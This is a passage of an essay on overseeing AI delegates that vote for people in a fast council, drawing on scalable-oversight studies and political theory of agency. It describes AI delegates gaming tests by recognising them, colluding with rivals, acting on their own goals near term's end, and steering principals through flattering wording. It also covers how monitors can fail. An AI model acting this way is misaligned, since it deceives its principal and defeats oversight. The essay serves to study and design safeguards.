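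Kolt calls AI monitors promising but potentially dangerous, because they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and because people who trust the monitors may rely on the agents more. If one company's model runs the delegate and both reviewers, a single flaw could affect all three. For treaties between rivals, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less sophisticated side design the AI that enforces the treaty and the more sophisticated side inspect it, which reduces the risk of hidden functions. A consumer association could build a simple reviewer and let the council's more advanced members examine it. As Bostrom and Shulman say of treaties, this fails if the less sophisticated side can't build anything capable enough.

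### How well do weaker judges do?

Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. A person with a single delegate is in a position they call *consultancy*, where one adviser argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate in consultancy than in *debate*, where two advisers argued for opposing answers. When the adviser was human, many of the judges' errors occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

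*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested an arrangement in which no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debate version, a critic agreed or disagreed. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judges on how well they identified both correct and incorrect solutions, with 100 as a perfect score.

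With three of the five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points. In those three pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. With the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, judges checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken, and summarised its disagreement as testimony. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues regard this explanation as a hypothesis.

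In the same study, a single independent critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. That suits someone who has one hour a week to oversee her delegate. If the delegate's account of a decision takes 150 words, a critique of the same length would double her reading but spare her a long exchange.

Weak judges may do better with advisers who cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreements step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper suggests that weak judges find an agreement easier to verify than a clever argument, while strong judges learn from the conflict. The householder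 would count as a weak judge, but if both delegates had the same flaw, their agreement would also be easy to follow.

These methods can fail when the gap in ability is large. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites 2024 research in which weak models could judge strong ones in some conditions, but not when the gap became too large. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Oversight can still help when the gap is large. In one of the pairs that benefited from a critic, the judge alone could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, against 62.5% for the stronger model.

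The judges in Elasky and colleagues' tests were also models, and every problem had a correct answer that a program could check. No program can check whether a delegate was right to give up some warmth for lower water charges, and Elasky and colleagues say they don't know whether their results carry over to such questions. Human judges tend to favour what they already believe, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats as a challenge for scalable oversight. The paper also notes that how much people gain from working with AI depends heavily on the task.

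### Rivals who report faults

A critic helps the householder more by choosing which decisions she reads than by commenting on a random sample. Suppose she recognises 50% of the violations she reads about, and 60% when she also reads a critique, a gain close to the best in Elasky and colleagues' results. If she reads 100 random decisions a week without critiques, she identifies a violation in about 5% of weeks. With critiques, she has time for only 50 decisions and identifies a violation in 3% of weeks.

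Now suppose critics search all 70,000 decisions and raise an alarm when they find a fault. If they catch 90% of the violations and wrongly object to 1% of the other decisions, they raise 762 alarms a week, of which 63, or 8%, are justified. By reading 50 of these alarms in her hour, she identifies a violation in about 92% of weeks. Even if the critics caught only one violation in ten, she would identify one in 26% of weeks. McCubbins and Schwartz's case for fire alarms seems to be stronger when the delegate is fast, because a slow principal has time to read so few of its decisions.

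The best-informed critics would be other members' delegates, who saw the bargaining, and the slow person or her association could pay them a bounty for justified alarms. To discourage false alarms, each critic could leave a deposit, which it would lose if its alarm was false. If the bounty is £100 and the deposit is £300, a critic that cares only about money should report a fault only when it is more than 75% sure.

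The critics would have no reason to report some of the worst faults. If her delegate sells her interests to the power company's delegate, the only witnesses are those two delegates, and both gain from the deal. A rival could also take a payment for its silence, or agree with her delegate to "discover" trivial faults and split the bounty. Such arrangements would be easy to make in a council whose members have dealt with one another for centuries. She would do better to hire some critics who never bargain in the council, though they would understand less of what they read.

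She also has to decide what happens when an alarm goes off. If it only sends her a message, the delegate may serve for eleven more months of its own time while she sleeps. If it suspends the delegate at once, her opponents have a strong reason to raise false alarms on the night of an important vote. The reviewer running at 100 times human speed could deal with this by spending four working days of its own time on an alarm and deciding within an hour of human time, which is about six weeks for the council.

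### Asking an earlier version

The householder could also compare the delegate with a snapshot saved on the day she approved it. As one safeguard against unwanted changes to digital minds, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states approve or veto later modifications after seeing their effects.

For routine checks, a reviewer could put the same questions to the delegate and the snapshot. Language models do not always answer a question the same way, so suppose the snapshot disagrees with itself on 5% of questions and a slightly drifted delegate disagrees with it on 8%. With 100 questions, chance could easily explain the difference between 5 disagreements and 8. With 1,000 questions, chance would almost never produce a difference as large as that between 50 and 80. If the questions were run in parallel, with ten minutes of thought each, the whole test would take ten minutes.

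But a drifted delegate that recognised the test could work out how it used to answer and repeat those answers, so the questions would have to look like ordinary council business. The snapshot would also need a briefing on matters that have changed since it was taken. Somebody would still have to judge any differences the test finds, because they may reflect something the delegate has learned.

The reviewer could also run a simpler test that needs no snapshot, giving the delegate the same proposal in two wordings and reporting every case in which its vote changes. *Building Political Superintelligence* reports that AI models recommending votes on shareholder proposals could match professional advisers quite well, but that small changes of wording easily flipped their recommendations. The test would not catch a delegate that was consistently disloyal, but it would show how easily a rival could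 trick an honest one. The essay also reports that agents given repetitive, grinding work were more likely to adopt the persona of aggrieved Marxists, and it calls for tools that can detect such drift before an agent acts on it.

### Terms, replacement and reserved matters

The surest way to limit drift is to keep the delegate's term short, so that it has little time to change. At a drift risk of 0.001 per subjective year, a delegate that serves for 28 calendar days has about a 7% chance of drifting.

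Under a fixed term, as employers know, an agent in its final weeks has nothing to fear from dismissal. A delegate that had acquired its own goals would therefore have the strongest reason to act on them just before it left, and could do so by making promises that bound its successor. The person it represents could forbid commitments that last longer than a few months, although others will offer less in return for promises that expire so soon. The outgoing delegate should not choose its successor or write the only briefing for it. The reviewers can write another from the log.

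She also has to decide what happens if she forgets to renew her delegate. Habermolt's users rarely revised what their agents wrote, so few people are likely to review a delegate thoroughly every month. If delegates renew automatically, most will stay for good, but if they lapse, most people will soon have no representative. As a compromise, a delegate that isn't renewed could still object to proposals and vote against them, but not make deals.

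A citizen can keep some decisions for herself. *Building Political Superintelligence* argues that if a human has to approve every decision, the system loses the advantages of speed and scale. The paper would require human oversight for decisions such as deploying a powerful new model or entering a new domain. For a citizen, the equivalent would be decisions that change who holds power over her, such as new voting rules or new limits on her right to dismiss her delegate.

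If she answers her delegate's questions twice a day, the council may have to wait up to 500 days of its own time for a reply. That puts her at a disadvantage unless the council's rules make everyone wait. The delegate can also easily avoid asking her about reserved matters. If it must ask before it spends £200 a year, it can make five commitments of £40 instead, so the limit has to apply to the total. The delegate also writes the question, so she should see the critic's version beside it. If she doesn't answer in time, the safest default is to vote against anything that would be hard to undo.

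### A duty of loyalty

No list of reserved matters will cover everything that comes up in 77 years. The law on human agents fills such gaps with a general duty of loyalty, and Kolt argues that AI agents need something similar, so that users don't have to write instructions for every situation. He draws on the *Restatement of Agency*, a standard summary of American law, under which an agent may not profit from the principal's transactions, support the other side, compete with her, or use her property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. The agent must interpret her instructions reasonably, in light of what she wants, and must try to tell her facts that she would want to know.

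Courts would have trouble applying parts of this to a delegate. Kolt points out that researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI system "knows", which matters if the law punishes it for withholding facts. Some companies would supply agents to both sides of a negotiation. *Building Political Superintelligence* asks what an agent would do if its user told it to file a complaint against the company that built it. The essay calls for something closer to a fiduciary obligation, a legal duty to put the user's interests first, and for technical ways to detect violations.

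Some of the old rules would also work differently at high speed. Agents can normally appoint sub-agents only with the principal's consent, or in emergencies when they can't reach her and have to protect her interests. To a delegate at *s* = 1,000, a principal who sleeps for eight hours is out of reach for eleven months. If courts applied the exception as it stands, the delegate could appoint sub-agents without her consent whenever she slept.

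A lawsuit that lasts eighteen months takes 1,500 years of the delegate's time, so the courts are too slow to correct the delegate itself. They can still make its supplier careful, because the supplier is a company that has money and owners and operates at the same speed as the court. Kolt warns that a simple application of agency law could undermine this, because people are less likely to be liable for agents they control less. A company could escape liability by making its delegates more autonomous. Kolt adapts a useful countermeasure from a proposal in privacy law, under which an agent is presumed disloyal unless it can explain how its actions served the user. If its delegate was loyal, a company with a complete log should be able to rebut that presumption fairly easily.

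Kolt wants AI agents to promote a wider range of interests than their users' own, because an agent that serves only its user may harm others. The householder has a personal reason to agree, since she cares about the couple next door. But the more interests a delegate may consider, the harder it is to show that it has betrayed her.

### One householder's mandate

The following mandate combines these remedies for a delegate at *s* = 1,000. The sums of money and time limits are illustrative.

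1. The delegate may comment, bargain, vote and appeal for her on electricity, heating and water charges. It may trade support between these subjects.
2. It may not accept any arrangement that leaves her home below 16°C for more than ten hours a winter, whatever the council calls that arrangement. It may not make any deal that moves the couple next door closer to the front of a queue for power cuts.
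3. It must ask her before it makes commitments that last more than three months or that together cost her more than £200 a year, and before it acts on any other subject. It must always ask about changes to voting rights, to the speed of council business, or to the rules on delegates.
4. It sends her questions at 07:00 and 19:00, each in 150 words with a critic's reply of the same length. It may wake her twice a month. If she doesn't answer in time, it votes against anything that would be hard to undo and abstains on the rest.
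5. The council keeps the log. A reviewer from a different supplier, at 100 times human speed, reads a random tenth of it, rules on alarms, and can suspend the delegate on one subject at a time. During a suspension, a copy of the approved snapshot may ask for delays and vote against proposals, but do nothing else.
6. The delegate may not appoint sub-agents outside its supplier, alter its reviewer, or help to choose its successor.
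7. She can narrow the mandate or dismiss the delegate at once. If she widens its powers, the change takes effect after seven days.
8. The mandate lapses after 28 days, or sooner if she dies, if the supplier changes the model, or if the council's rules change so much that one of these limits no longer has a clear meaning. Unless she renews it, a new copy of the approved snapshot takes over with the powers in clause 5.

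Clause 2 protects her warmth rather than her electricity supply, so the council can't get round it by replacing power cuts with a market in "lent" heat. The seven days in clause 7 give her time to reconsider if somebody has talked her into a change. The last condition in clause 8 adapts an old rule of agency law, under which an agent's authority ends when the agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer consent.

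On the night of the vote on power cuts, this mandate would let the delegate take the water deal at two o'clock if the deal stayed within her budget and spared the couple next door. If the bloc also wanted her support for a new rule on voting rights, the delegate would have to refuse or use one of the month's two chances to wake her.

Reviewing all this would take her an hour on Sundays and a few minutes on most days. She would still depend on the reviewer's supplier being independent of the delegate's, and on somebody having written the clauses well. Few people would draft eight such clauses themselves. Most would accept the standard mandate that came with the delegate, so whoever wrote it would decide what delegates had to ask thousands of households.

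## Does a faithful delegate give people agency, or only its appearance?

Suppose the eight clauses work as intended. After a year, the householder's reviews have found nothing serious, her home has stayed warm, and the couple next door have not moved up any list for power cuts. The council has meanwhile experienced a thousand years of argument, and her part in it has been to answer short questions at breakfast and supper. She may feel that politics now happens without her, even though she keeps getting the results she wants.

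### Four ways to have a say

A person can have a say in a decision in at least four senses. She may get the *outcome* she wants. She may have *control*, the ability to change the outcome if she wants to. She may have an *understanding* of what the decision does and why it came out as it did. Or she may have *participation*, a share in the arguing and voting that produce the decision. In a family or a small club, people usually have all four, but three cases show that a person can have some without the others.

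A client in London is asleep when her opponent asks a court in California to freeze her bank account. Her lawyer persuades the court to refuse. At breakfast the lawyer takes ten minutes to explain what happened, and the client can then read the papers, change her instructions or hire someone else. She took no part in the hearing, but hardly anyone would say she lost her agency overnight, because she can still take part in whatever comes next.

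No British monarch has refused to sign a bill since 1708. The king reads state papers, meets the prime minister every week and probably understands the government's business better than almost any of his subjects, but he gets the outcome he wants only when his ministers happen to want it too.

The last person wakes to find a thousand subjective years of settled law. At *s* = 1,000, this would take a year-long coma. At a million times human speed, which Shulman and Bostrom think may be possible, it would take one long night's sleep.

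| | Client asleep for a night | Monarch who signs everything | Person who wakes to a thousand years of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Yes | When the ministers agree with him | Yes, if her delegate stayed faithful |
| Control | Yes, from breakfast | On paper | Over future decisions |
| Understanding | Yes, in ten minutes | Often good | A rough outline |
| Participation | From the next hearing | Private advice | None so far |

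Agency depends on more than outcomes or understanding. The person who woke to a thousand years of law is worse off than the client, even though their outcomes are equally good, and the king has little say despite his understanding. The householder's position depends on speed. At *s* = 10 it is close to the client's, and at higher speeds it becomes more like that of the person who woke late.

### Representing people and looking after them

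In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin held that a representative acts in the interest of the people represented and stays responsive to them. The representative needs room for judgement, since someone who only carries messages is not really acting for anybody. The represented must also be capable of acting and judging for themselves. By this standard, someone who manages a baby's savings takes care of the baby but doesn't represent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* notes that Pitkin wanted citizens to protect the autonomy of both the representative and the represented, and did not want theorists to resolve the tension between these demands.

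Pitkin contrasted this with Burke's view that interests are objective and "unattached". If Burke was right, a clever enough mind could work out the householder's interest in electricity policy without asking her, and her own opinion could add only error. On Pitkin's account, she has a role even if her delegate is cleverer than she is.

Pitkin thought a government could represent people without constant instructions from them. It could act on matters about which they had no opinion, provided it was ready to respond once they formed one. The householder can therefore sleep through a vote and still have a representative in Pitkin's sense, as long as the council can still respond by the time she has an opinion and she goes on forming opinions.

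### Freedom at someone else's pleasure

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that control matters even to someone who likes every outcome. In his republican theory of freedom, one party *dominates* another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to follow the interests and opinions of the people affected. A master who never interferes still dominates his slaves, because he could interfere at any time.

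Sparrow (2023) applies this theory to superintelligent AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. He argues that an AI that always treated people well would leave them like a kind owner's pets, which can roam the house only as long as the owner allows it. On this view, aligning the AI would make people safer without making them free.

Sparrow describes an AI too powerful for anyone to overrule, whereas the householder can dismiss her delegate whenever she likes. He accepts that an AI could serve as an executive that carries out people's decisions. But he insists that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that those who hold it must give reasons that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop them if the reasons fail.

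Her right to dismiss the delegate is a check of this kind only if she has an alternative. Delegates are fast enough that a replacement can learn the council's business within days, but that would not help if one company supplied every competent delegate. Pettit's informal test of domination is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. The householder would fail it if she worded her complaints carefully to avoid upsetting her delegate.

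The council is harder to check than the delegate. Pettit does not think laws dominate people who can contest them more or less effectively in public discussion, speaking for themselves and for their groups. The delegate can contest a rule for her within minutes, but if she wants to contest it herself, she has to start after the council has moved on. Suppose that in each month of council time, one more agreement comes to rely on a given rule, such as a contract whose price depends on the order of power cuts. To reopen the rule responsibly, she would want to read at least 150 words about each agreement.

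| *s* | Agreements after one night | Reading time | Agreements after one week | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | Under a minute | 23 | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 | 11 | 7 minutes | 230 | 2 hours 18 minutes |
| 10,000 | 110 | 1 hour 6 minutes | 2,300 | 23 hours |

The rate of one a month is invented, and the table leaves out agreements that depend on the ones it includes. Each agreement also has parties who will resist changing it or want compensation. Something similar already happens on a small scale at Habermolt, the website where agents deliberate for their users. Low and colleagues report that when a user corrects their agent's memory, the correction affects only what the agent writes later. The user has to find and fix each earlier opinion by hand, so the more active an agent has been, the more work a correction takes.

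People can reverse a decision most easily when its effects arrive slowly. In 427 BC the Athenian Assembly voted to execute the men of Mytilene, a city that had revolted, and sent a ship with the order. According to Thucydides, the Assembly changed its mind the next day, and a second ship arrived just in time. Similarly, a rule on power cuts that the council passes in September cuts nobody off before winter. But other members' reliance on the rule grows at their speed, so it builds up overnight.

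Pettit's demand for a check that works whatever the delegate wants is reasonable at present, though it can seem too strict. If all the householder's neighbours combined, they could take her house, yet nobody thinks that the street dominates her. She can rely on their never combining because she knows a good deal about neighbours, but she knows much less about what a delegate will want after centuries. Sparrow says that even an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people would dominate them, since it could harm them if it wanted to, though he admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He adds that fixing an AI's motives for ever would also be dangerous, because its fixed idea of people's interests could come to differ from their own.

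### Control that follows a person's reasons

Another account of control is much more favorable to delegates. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons and vehicles would require. They did not think it was enough for a human to press the button. A soldier who fires whenever a light comes on is part of the process, but nothing the soldier thinks affects the decision.

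They proposed two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

The monarch is in much the same position as the soldier. The householder's delegate does better because it tracks her reasons. If she hadn't cared about the couple next door, it would have made different deals. Getting up at two o'clock to approve a water deal she couldn't follow would have involved her more but given her less control. Tracking can in principle work at any speed, as long as she tells the delegate promptly when her reasons change. If she changes her mind on a Tuesday and mentions it on Sunday, then at *s* = 1,000 the delegate will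 have spent nearly fourteen years of its own time acting on her old reasons.

Tracing is harder. By the end of a 28-day mandate, the delegate has 77 years of experience. Its supplier knows how it behaved in tests, and the householder knows what she asked it to do. If it makes a terrible bargain in its sixtieth year, both could honestly say that they hadn't understood what it was capable of by then.

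Neither condition requires the householder to understand the council's decisions. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that public decisions are legitimate only if the people they affect can participate in them and understand them. He warned of "algocracy", by which he meant government that algorithms organise and constrain. He worried that such systems collect and use data in secret and, separately, that people cannot follow their reasoning even when nothing is secret. Transparency laws can help with secrecy, but they can't make a complicated decision simple. Danaher doubted that any of the remedies he considered, including human reviewers and partnerships between individuals and algorithms, would fully solve the problem.

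A delegate is a partnership of this kind. With a fast council, the difficulty would remain even if every document were public and in plain English, because the householder would need 19 years of full-time reading to get through what the delegate reads in a week.

Still, people already live under laws they have not read. Most taxpayers couldn't explain the tax code, but they want to know what they owe, roughly why, and where to complain. A delegate could answer those questions better than any government office does now, in as much detail as its principal wanted. The principal would probably understand more about how the council's rules affect her, but much less about how the council makes them.

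### The case for handing decisions over

People routinely rely on others to act for them when they hire lawyers, elect legislators and put their savings into funds that choose companies and vote on their shares. Few savers could name the companies they own, and hardly any feel less free because of it. Some people would also delegate to AI. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was over 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain.

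Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, defends handing decisions over to AI in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 reply to Kulveit and colleagues. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, describes the reply as rough notes that test the edges of their thesis. Davidson writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could be much better on every count. He argues that it could therefore increase people's "effective control" of their situation, and that refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. He compares humans making big decisions in such a world to a ten-year-old making them now. He thinks what matters is whether the decisions are good for humans, or are the ones humans would have wanted.

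This is a serious argument, because delegating a task can give people more control over its outcome. A passenger who insisted on flying the plane herself would have less control over whether she reached Lisbon. There is also evidence that people often overrate their own judgement. Collins, who has argued for giving more decisions to AI, cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which statistical predictions outperformed human judgement in some domains.

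Handing over to AIs may also become hard to avoid. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that people will be unable to control sufficiently capable AI systems, so one of the main strategies for managing AI risk is to leave nearly all of the work to AIs, including strategic decisions. Under its proposal, those AIs must not be scheming, must be aligned and effective enough for the job, and should be only slightly more capable than the work demands.

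The householder's realistic alternative is to have no delegate, which is also worse. She wakes to a rule that the council made with nobody arguing for her. The outcome has probably gone against her, she had no part in the debate, and she has to contest the rule with no one to explain it. The council's speed causes much of what she lacks, and a delegate gives some of it back.

A reply to Davidson, apparently by Kulveit, raises the question of whom aligned AIs would serve. If a government's AIs serve the government as an institution, no human has real power over it and officials only rubber-stamp its decisions. If they serve a particular person, such as the president, a republic becomes a personal dictatorship. The reply also gives a reason to doubt that formal power will keep producing real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected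 customs in the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in customs and could spend the money, but he now has neither power.

One commenter objected that kings did not lose their powers by such quiet steps. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. By this analogy, AI would violently take over some countries and others would then surrender, which is a different danger. The English aristocracy, which Duvenaud discussed in his interview with Wiblin, is a better example of quiet loss. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but most of the new industrial wealth went to other people.

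The dilemma about whom AIs serve applies to the council, where an AI clerk or judge loyal to the institution could outlast any human's attempt to redirect it. A personal delegate avoids the dilemma because it has one human principal. Davidson proposes addressing many oversight problems by giving everyone an AI that actively represents their political interests. That would help only if these delegates could still change how the institution behaves.

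Davidson also raises a difficulty for his own view. Some people's idea of a good future might involve actual humans deliberating together about what that future should be. Their AIs could simulate this deliberation and carry out its conclusions, but if it matters that real people take part, this could still leave most of the value unrealised.

### Views that nobody has argued with

Many democratic theorists think it matters whether people take part in political debate themselves, because people work out what they want partly by arguing about it. Lechterman writes that people can fully develop and validate their preferences only by exchanging reasons in public, which helps to separate their considered views from impulses and mistakes. He makes this a central objection to the physicist César Hidalgo's proposal that personal bots should negotiate legislation with one another.

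The householder began the night of the vote with an opinion about who should lose power first. Her delegate then spent 300 days hearing objections to it, but nobody argued with her. If the delegate kept to her opinion throughout, the debate tested its skill as an advocate and did not change her mind. If it changed position where it thought she would have, it returned with a view she had never held, based on arguments she had never heard.

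Low and colleagues recognise this problem at Habermolt. They say that a main reason to deliberate is that reasoned exchange changes people's preferences, and that agents do most of this work on their site. Users may still change their minds after reading the winning statement, but an edit to an opinion doesn't show whether the agent had it wrong or the person has since been persuaded. They also warn that agents that misrepresent their users could distort decisions while creating "the appearance of broad participation".

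The Cosmos Institute essay *Politics Cannot be Simulated* distinguishes politics as a way of adding up preferences from politics as a way of forming citizens. In Athens, about 30,000 men had full political rights. The Assembly met about forty times a year, and a lottery chose a new Council of Five Hundred every year to run the state's business. A few professional administrators could have decided things faster, but the essay argues that the Athenians kept the slower arrangement because its purpose was to produce citizens.

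The essay cites later versions of the idea in John Stuart Mill, who valued public duties because they make people weigh interests other than their own, and in Alexis de Tocqueville, who studied American democracy in the 1830s. Tocqueville thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but worth keeping for what they taught the jurors. He also feared a mild, far-seeing "tutelary power" that would look after people so thoroughly that they became a timid flock with the government as shepherd. Unlike that government, a faithful delegate pursues its principal's own aims, but it could still leave her with as little practice in self-government.

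That loss should worry even people who care only about outcomes, because a delegate needs a principal with views to represent. Some participants in Fell's energy study already preferred their agent's answers to their own. If a generation grew up without ever arguing about public questions, its delegates would have less and less to represent and would rely more on the model's defaults.

Lack of practice would also make her a worse supervisor. Collins cites Bainbridge (1983), who observed that when machines do the routine work and leave the exceptions to a human, the human gets less practice for handling them. Collins also cites Endsley and Kiris (1995), who found that operators whom automation had taken "out of the loop" were worse at noticing errors and stepping in. The householder reserved questions about voting rights and the council's speed for herself, so she would face the most important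 decisions with almost no experience of the ordinary ones.

There are good replies to the argument from formation. Athenian citizens made up only about a tenth of the people under Athens' authority, and they had time for politics partly because women and slaves did much of the work. The essay concedes that few people today would say their political systems sharpen their capacity for self-government, so delegates might take very little away from most people. Its evidence is mainly historical and philosophical, and its claim that people who practise politics judge political questions better needs testing. One test would be to ask jurors about public policy before and after they serve.

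People could also practise politics in settings slower than the council. The essay doubts that any AI system could form citizens, because formation comes from sharing responsibility for consequences with people who will live with them. But it accepts that AI could make it easier to start, by explaining a planning document or helping neighbours to meet. Before writing her mandate, the householder could spend an evening with the couple next door and others on the network, arguing about who should lose power first. In Athens, one citizen in sixty took part in government each year. Matching that rate in a region of 100,000 households, counting one member from each, would require about 1,700 places. Participants would have real responsibility only if the meetings' conclusions bound the delegates, and they would then have to settle in advance questions that the council might argue about for centuries.

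### Who describes the choice

Whether a delegate has drifted depends on what the person it represents would endorse, but that person learns most of what she knows about the council from the delegate.

Suppose the delegate takes the water deal and describes it to her in one of two ways. It could say that her home has moved down the queue for power cuts in return for her support for water meters. Or it could say that she has agreed to back a measure that will raise bills for large families, and that her home has moved down the queue. Both descriptions are true, but she might well approve the deal after reading the first and reject it after reading the second. The delegate can work on the wording for weeks of its own time during one hour of hers, and it knows her well enough to guess how she will react.

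This can go wrong even if nobody intends to manipulate her. If she tends to renew delegates whose reports please her, pleasing reports will become more common. Davidson describes a version of this in which people prefer AI that flatters them, companies supply it, and nobody hears the hard truths. He doubts that this pressure would prevent warnings altogether. He argues that AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and that this honesty may carry over to other subjects. The householder can check very little of what happens in the council, so she would depend heavily on that honesty carrying over.

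An intent-aligned delegate would try not to manipulate a principal who doesn't want to be manipulated. But it still has to choose how to word what it tells her, and any wording will influence her somewhat. It could ask her which kinds of influence she accepts, but the wording of that question would also influence her answer.

She needs sources of information that the delegate does not write, such as the critic's reply beside each question and neighbours who have different delegates. She can also tell for herself whether her house is cold, and she will hear about it if the couple next door lose their electricity. But she will have no such evidence of changes to voting rights until she needs to vote.

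A consumer association could measure how much wording affects approval by showing a random half of its members the delegate's account of a decision and the other half a critic's account. If 90% approved after reading the delegate's account and 60% after reading the critic's, the answers of at least three in ten members would depend on which account they read. Approval under both accounts would be much better evidence that a decision is what the members want.

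### What survives as speed rises

A delegate can secure outcomes for its principal at any speed, as long as it stays faithful and is strong enough to compete. She can also keep control over future decisions if she can dismiss the delegate, has a real choice of replacements, and can count on the council to respond to new instructions. Her control over past decisions weakens in proportion to *s*, because other members come to rely on those decisions while she sleeps. A better delegate would not change this, since the delay comes from her.

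At almost any speed, she can understand how decisions affect her if she has more than one source. She can also follow the reasoning behind a few decisions she picks. Danaher's stronger requirement, that people understand how public decisions are made, is already unmet for most decisions at *s* = 1,000.

As *s* rises, the householder first loses the ability to take part in the council's own debates. If she needs a day to think about each argument and a serious debate takes five exchanges, then at *s* = 10 the council waits 50 of its own days for her, which a human parliament would find normal. At *s* = 100 it waits about 16 months, which it might accept for a constitutional change. At *s* = 1,000 it waits nearly fourteen years. At that speed she can take part only in human-speed discussions about what delegates should aim for, and these give her some agency if their conclusions bind the delegates.

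A householder's answers to her delegate would show whether her remaining role is real. A delegate that consults her wisely will mostly ask when it doesn't know what she wants, so she should refuse its suggestions fairly often. If each answer were as uncertain as a coin toss, the chance of her saying yes twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. If she has approved everything for a year, her delegate is asking about the wrong things or wording its questions to get a yes, and her approval means little more than the king's signature.
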